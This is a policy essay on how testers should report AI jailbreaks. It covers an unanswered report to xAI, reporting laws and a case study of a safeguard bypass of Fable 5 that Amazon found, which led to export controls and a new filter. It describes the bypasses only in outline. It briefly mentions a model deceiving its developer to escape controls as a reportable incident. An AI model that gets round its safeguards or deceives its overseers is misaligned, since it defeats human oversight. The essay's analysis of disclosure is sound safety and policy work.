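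xAI, now SpaceXAI, sent only an automated reply to Barton-Cooper's report, although instructions for a chemical weapon are potentially more serious than either of the leaks. Without a person to talk to, he couldn't agree an embargo or find out whether the company had fixed the jailbreak. He and Gleave described the episode ten months later without revealing the technique. A tester in this position can go to CERT/CC, as Kuszmar did. However, X provided no statement for the April 2025 note after CERT/CC notified it about the jailbreaks in Grok.

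### Evidence that disclosure protects users

EchoLeak and ShadowLeak are good evidence that a private report can lead to a repair before attackers learn the details, but they can't show how many attacks the reports prevented. Companies and researchers have more reason to publicise a successful repair than a report that didn't lead to one, so the published cases probably make the process look more successful than it is.

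The security firm VulnCheck counted 1,061 vulnerabilities in ordinary software that people found with AI's help and disclosed in the first half of 2026 (Joos, 2026, *AI finds plenty of security flaws*). Attackers had exploited 14 of them, or 1.3 per cent, about the same as the rate for all vulnerabilities. Most published flaws therefore don't lead to a confirmed attack, although some attacks go unnoticed.

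About 23 per cent of the flaws that attackers exploited had a confirmed attack on or before the day of disclosure, so longer secrecy would not have protected the first victims. The median time from disclosure to the first confirmed attack fell from 120 days to 80 in a year, which leaves users less time to install a fix. It is unclear from these figures whether attackers learned of the other flaws from the publications or would have found them anyway.

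Similar figures are harder to get for jailbreaks, because usually only the model's owner can see who has tried one. An owner could search its logs for a reported technique and publish how many accounts used it before the report, during the embargo and after publication. If use rose sharply after publication and many attempts still succeeded, the tester had probably revealed too much or published too soon. If many accounts were already using the technique before the report, a long embargo would have protected few people.

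## Reporting a model flaw to a government

A coordinator such as CERT/CC can warn a model's owner but can't force the owner to act. Governments have more power, and some laws now require AI companies to report serious problems to them. These laws apply to the company that makes or supplies the system, not to outside testers, and most require a report only after harm has occurred or an attack has begun.

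| Rule | Who must report, and to whom | Trigger | Deadline | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | The provider, to a national market surveillance authority | A serious incident | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 August 2026 in the original Act; see below |
| EU AI Act, most capable general-purpose models | The provider, to the EU's AI Office | A serious incident | "Without undue delay" | 2 August 2025 |
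| EU Cyber Resilience Act | The manufacturer, to a national response team and the EU cyber agency ENISA | A vulnerability that attackers are exploiting, or a severe security incident | Warning within 24 hours, fuller notice within 72 | 11 September 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | The developer of a frontier model, to the state's Office of Emergency Services | A critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 1 January 2026 |
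| US executive order of 2 June 2026 | Nobody; participation is voluntary | None | None | Clearinghouse announced 14 July 2026 |

### What the European rules cover

Under the AI Act, a serious incident is a failure of an AI system that leads to a death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. A universal jailbreak that a tester reports privately is not a serious incident, however dangerous it might become, because it has not yet led to any of these outcomes.

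The rule for high-risk systems covers uses such as recruitment and running critical infrastructure. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the main high-risk requirements to as late as December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. If the medical chatbot counts as a medical device, its owner would report injuries mainly under the EU's separate rules for such devices.

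The rule for general-purpose models applies to those the Act treats as posing a systemic risk. The Act presumes this of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The EU's code of practice gives signatories firm deadlines for a first report: two days for disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach such as the theft of model weights, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm.

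The Cyber Resilience Act covers software and hardware sold in the EU, including any remote processing that a product needs and that its manufacturer is responsible for. A phone app that depends on its maker's hosted model could bring that model within the Act, but a chatbot that people use only through a website is probably outside it. It is also unclear whether downloadable weights count as software. An authorised test of a covered product doesn't trigger the duty to report, because that duty depends on evidence that a malicious person has exploited the vulnerability without permission.

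Anyone who believes a company has broken the AI Act, including an outsider, can complain to a market surveillance authority. From 11 December 2027, the Cyber Resilience Act will also let anyone voluntarily report a vulnerability to a national response team or ENISA.

### California's SB 53

SB 53 applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its definition of a critical safety incident includes a theft of weights or a loss of control, if either causes death or injury. It also includes harm from a catastrophic risk, such as a model helping with a biological weapon that kills more than 50 people. A model deceiving its developer to escape the developer's controls also counts if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. The break-ins during Irregular's tests injured nobody and would probably not qualify.

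California's Office of Emergency Services must also accept reports of critical safety incidents from the public, so a tester may report one. But the law gives testers no special way to report a jailbreak that hasn't yet caused such an incident.

### The clearinghouse in the executive order

Executive Order 14409 (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026) required the US Treasury to form an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse within 30 days. The White House announced the clearinghouse, named Gold Eagle, on 14 July, according to K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026). The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities* reported that companies, operators of critical infrastructure and open-source software providers can take part.

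The clearinghouse uses AI to find vulnerabilities in ordinary software, checks them and coordinates the distribution of patches. A bug that exposes a patient's messages would fit that purpose. The order doesn't mention jailbreaks, and a prompt that defeats a model's safeguards would not fit easily within the clearinghouse's work. *Policy Pulse* criticised the order for not explaining how vulnerabilities found by machines would reach the people who defend systems. The order mentions distributing patches but sets no procedure or deadline for doing so.

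Another part of the order directed agencies to design a voluntary system in which developers could give the government access to powerful models before release. The order stated that this part did not authorise a compulsory licence for releasing a model. Ten days after President Trump signed the order, his administration used export law to demand a licence for two models.

### Claude Fable 5 from release to return

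Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards. It provided Mythos 5, which has the same underlying model but fewer safeguards, only to selected partners for defensive security work. Amazon, one of those partners, found a way to bypass some of Fable 5's safeguards. None of the reporting duties above appears to have required Amazon to tell the US government.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives the main dates of what followed. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) and Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* supply most of the detail about the first few days.

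| Date in June and July 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases both models |
| 11 June | Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, tells White House officials about the bypass, then calls Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent |
| 12 June, 1 p.m. Eastern | Officials give Anthropic 90 minutes to withdraw the models, according to a source at the company |
| 12 June, just after 5 p.m. | The Commerce Department imposes export controls |
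| 12 June, about 10 p.m. | Anthropic has taken both models offline |
| 14 June | Senior Anthropic technical staff are in Washington for talks |
| 16 June | The talks end without a deal |
| 26 June | The government lets a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | The government lifts the controls |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide |

Accounts of the first contact differ. The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026), a report from the *Financial Times*, dates Jassy's conversation with officials to 12 June. Axios reported that at least five other companies also called officials on the evening of 11 June or the next morning.

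The controls barred foreign nationals from using either model, even inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, and the ban also covered its foreign employees, so the company suspended both models for everyone. Charlie Bullock, of the research group LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the order was on "very shaky legal ground", because the legal powers it relied on were not designed for publicly accessible AI systems.

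### Whether Amazon told Anthropic first

Press reports support the view that Amazon told Anthropic, but they don't establish when. Herrera and Nolan wrote that Amazon "promptly notified" Anthropic, without giving a date. The Irish Times reported that Amazon shared its findings with Anthropic first. In its account, Anthropic described the report and the government's response, but didn't say when it received the report.

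If Amazon's researchers found the bypass in the released model, as Herrera and Nolan reported, Anthropic had at most about two days' notice before Jassy spoke to officials, and possibly much less. Mowshowitz, in *The Once And Future Fable #3*, quotes a claim by a *WIRED* reporter's source that Jassy tried to call Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and called Bessent when Amodei didn't answer. Amazon's researchers could still have sent their findings to Anthropic's technical staff before that call.

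It is also unclear who started the exchange with the government. Sources familiar with Amazon told Herrera and Nolan that Jassy raised the bypass during a call already scheduled on another subject. But *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down Anthropic's model* (Nolan, 2026) cites a *Politico* source who said the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model. If officials requested the tests, they would have expected to hear the results; otherwise, Amazon chose to take a finding about another company's product to the government within days of its release.

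Amazon's public statement leaves both possibilities open. Amazon said that because it is a large cloud provider, "it's not uncommon for governments to seek our counsel on potential security risks", and that it doesn't share details of those discussions. It did not confirm to the Washington Examiner that it had tested the models at all (*Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses*, 2026).

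Amazon had competing interests. GeekWire reported that it had invested $13 billion in Anthropic since 2023 and planned to invest up to $20 billion more. It therefore stood to lose from the suspension, but it also needed good relations with the government. According to Herrera and Nolan, Jassy told Bessent that he was worried about the cyber capabilities of every leading developer's models, not just Anthropic's.

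### The administration's account

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science and technology advisers, gave the administration's version on 13 June. He wrote that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found the bypass, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026). He said that officials asked Amodei to fix it or withdraw the model, and that they "reluctantly" imposed the controls when Amodei refused.

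Sacks was defending an administration he advises, and he had repeatedly clashed with Anthropic. He also said his account was what he believed after talking to people inside and outside the government, so at least part of it was second-hand. But other officials gave similar accounts. In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), a source familiar with the administration's thinking said Anthropic had initially refused to do anything because it didn't consider the issue real.

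The administration's concern had a reasonable basis. Anthropic had decided that the model was too dangerous to release publicly without strong safeguards. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* points out that Fable 5 might pose a risk serious enough to justify government intervention if people could easily get past those safeguards. An official told Axios that the administration didn't regard other companies' models as a similar threat, because none exceeded the level Mythos had set.

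### Anthropic's account

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* said that the order gave no specific details of the danger and that the government had provided only verbal evidence. The company had reviewed a report that it believed was the basis for the order. It considered the bypass narrow and objected to "recalling a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people" because of it.

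A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had not refused to resolve the issue. Both this and Sacks's account could be true if Anthropic refused to withdraw the model but was willing to work on a fix. Security experts told the *Financial Times* that fixing this kind of problem would take weeks, so telling Anthropic to fix it within 90 minutes would have amounted to telling it to withdraw the model.

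The two sides also disagree about how much warning Anthropic received. An official told Axios that the government spent hours early on 12 June trying to persuade the company to withdraw Fable 5. Anthropic's source described the 1 p.m. call and said it included no details of the threat. Neither side has released a record of the calls, and both had reason to make the other look careless. Anthropic had lost its newest product while preparing to list its shares, and the administration had to justify an unprecedented order.

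Anthropic said the government had explicitly approved Fable 5's release. A source close to the company told Axios only that Anthropic had notified the government several times and that the government hadn't objected. Government testers had examined the model before release. But even explicit approval wouldn't have settled how officials should respond to a bypass that nobody had found yet.

### Katie Moussouris's review

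Anthropic gave Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris and asked for her opinion. Moussouris created Microsoft's first bug bounty, helped write the international standards for vulnerability disclosure, and sits on a Commerce Department advisory committee. She concluded in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that the researchers had obtained help with ordinary defensive work and that the order was misguided.

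Moussouris told the Washington Examiner that the researchers had used only publicly known vulnerabilities and ones they had planted in test code. They reported no new vulnerabilities in real software. She argued that no repair could stop the behaviour without making the model worse at helping defenders.

She said that Anthropic wasn't paying her, according to an *Atlantic* article that Willison (2026) quoted. But Anthropic chose her and decided what to show her, her company advises organisations on handling vulnerabilities, and she signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. Her technical description is still the most useful public evidence about the report, because she appeared to be the only outside expert who had read it. A US official mentioned the government's own tests to Axios (*How the world's top AI models were revived*, 2026), but her description doesn't cover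 what the government learned from them.

The choice of reviewer also made the dispute worse. Axios reported that administration officials regarded Moussouris as a political opponent. Her politics don't affect whether her technical description is correct, but either side would have found it harder to dismiss a reviewer they had both chosen.

### What the bypass added

Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit one. Anthropic then gave the same problems to less capable models. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 could find the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tested could produce the exploit demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models.

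This is good evidence that the results in Amazon's report gave attackers little they couldn't get elsewhere. Anthropic had a stake in that conclusion, but other specialists agreed. Alex Stamos, a former Facebook security chief who organised the open letter, had spoken to technical staff involved and said the findings didn't appear unique to Anthropic's models, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026).

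A bypass is still a problem even if its known results are harmless, and the comparison doesn't show what else this one might have unlocked. Mowshowitz considers this argument and proposes a test to answer it. Researchers would take real software with an unpatched vulnerability that Mythos can exploit but Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 can't, then use the bypass to try to exploit it through Fable 5, without knowing in advance where the vulnerability was. If they succeeded, the bypass would have given them something the weaker models couldn't. Mowshowitz expected them to fail, but thought Anthropic should have taken Fable 5 down anyway while it argued its case.

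### The new filter and its cost

Anthropic trained a new filter on the behaviour in Amazon's report. The company says the filter blocks the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases, and that in the remaining cases the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. Government testers at CAISI examined the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were extremely strong.

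The new filter also blocks more harmless requests during routine programming and debugging. Moussouris was therefore too pessimistic about whether a filter could stop the reported technique, but right that stopping it would make the model less useful to defenders. Anthropic didn't say how many more harmless requests the filter blocks, so outsiders can't judge whether stopping the technique was worth the lost usefulness.

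When the filter blocks a request, Fable 5 tells the user and passes the request to Opus 4.8. According to Anthropic's own comparison, Opus 4.8 can find the same vulnerabilities. Unless Opus 4.8's safeguards stop the request, the repair may have done more to change which model answers than to limit what an attacker can learn. The repair did convince the government that Anthropic had closed the reported gap, which was the condition for lifting the controls.

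### Telling the owner or the authority first

Telling the owner first lets the people who can repair the model reproduce the flaw and correct mistakes in the report. It also keeps the details within a small group. The AI Act requires businesses that use high-risk systems to report a serious incident in this order, first to the provider and then to the authorities. But the owner may play down the flaw or do nothing, while officials who could protect the public don't know about it.

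A tester who goes to an authority first can prevent the owner from burying the report. This is the better choice if the owner is deliberately hiding a danger or has threatened the tester. But officials may lack the expertise to judge the flaw, and may act before anyone has checked the evidence. Some US agencies also carry out cyber operations and might want to use a software vulnerability instead of having it fixed. An order against the model can harm people who had nothing to do with the flaw, as happened when security teams using Mythos 5 lost access to it because of the Fable 5 controls.

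Telling the model's owner and the government authority at the same time makes it harder for either to control how the flaw is described. This suits a flaw that could soon cause mass harm, such as a jailbreak that reliably gets the model to help with biological weapons. However, the owner and the authority start with different levels of knowledge, and they may press each other for answers before either has reproduced the flaw.

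For a narrow bypass with no known attacks, such as the one Amazon reported, it makes sense to tell the owner first and allow a short time to respond, perhaps two days. The tester can tell the authority when that time ends, or sooner if an attack begins. Whoever is told first, the authority should get the same written report as the owner, stating what the tester measured, whether other models can do the same thing, and what the tester doesn't know. The best recipient is a technical body such as CAISI. A phone call from a chief executive to a Treasury secretary is much more likely to leave out the caveats in the researcher's report.

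### What a severity scale or an embargo would have changed

Anthropic published a draft severity scale after the dispute. The Fable 5 bypass would have received the lowest grade on that scale if the grader accepted Anthropic's comparison with weaker models. The administration could have replied that the researchers had tested only easy problems. An agreed scale would not have ended the argument, but it would have focused both sides on whether the bypass unlocked anything that other models couldn't do, which they could test.

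The grade would also need agreed consequences. Anthropic has promised to begin preliminary countermeasures immediately for the most severe jailbreaks, to monitor its main reporting channels around the clock, and to notify the government quickly of significant findings. These promises are voluntary and don't specify when a model should go offline. A developer and a government could agree, for example, that the developer has several weeks to repair a narrow bypass with no capability gain, but must pause the model within hours if a bypass is broad and greatly helps experts.

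An embargo could have provided the time for that repair. The government lifted the controls 18 days after imposing them, well within the 45 days that CERT/CC normally allows. But an ordinary embargo restricts only public disclosure, so it wouldn't have stopped Amazon from calling officials. To help in a case like this, an embargo would need rules on which officials may see the report, who may show it to outside reviewers, and what evidence the owner receives before the government acts.

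Waiting would have been dangerous if the bypass had turned out to be serious, because Fable 5 would have stayed available throughout. Anthropic could have reduced that risk by sending all security-related programming requests to Opus 4.8 while CAISI tested the bypass. This would have inconvenienced many programmers but left Fable 5 available for other work and Mythos 5 available to its partners.
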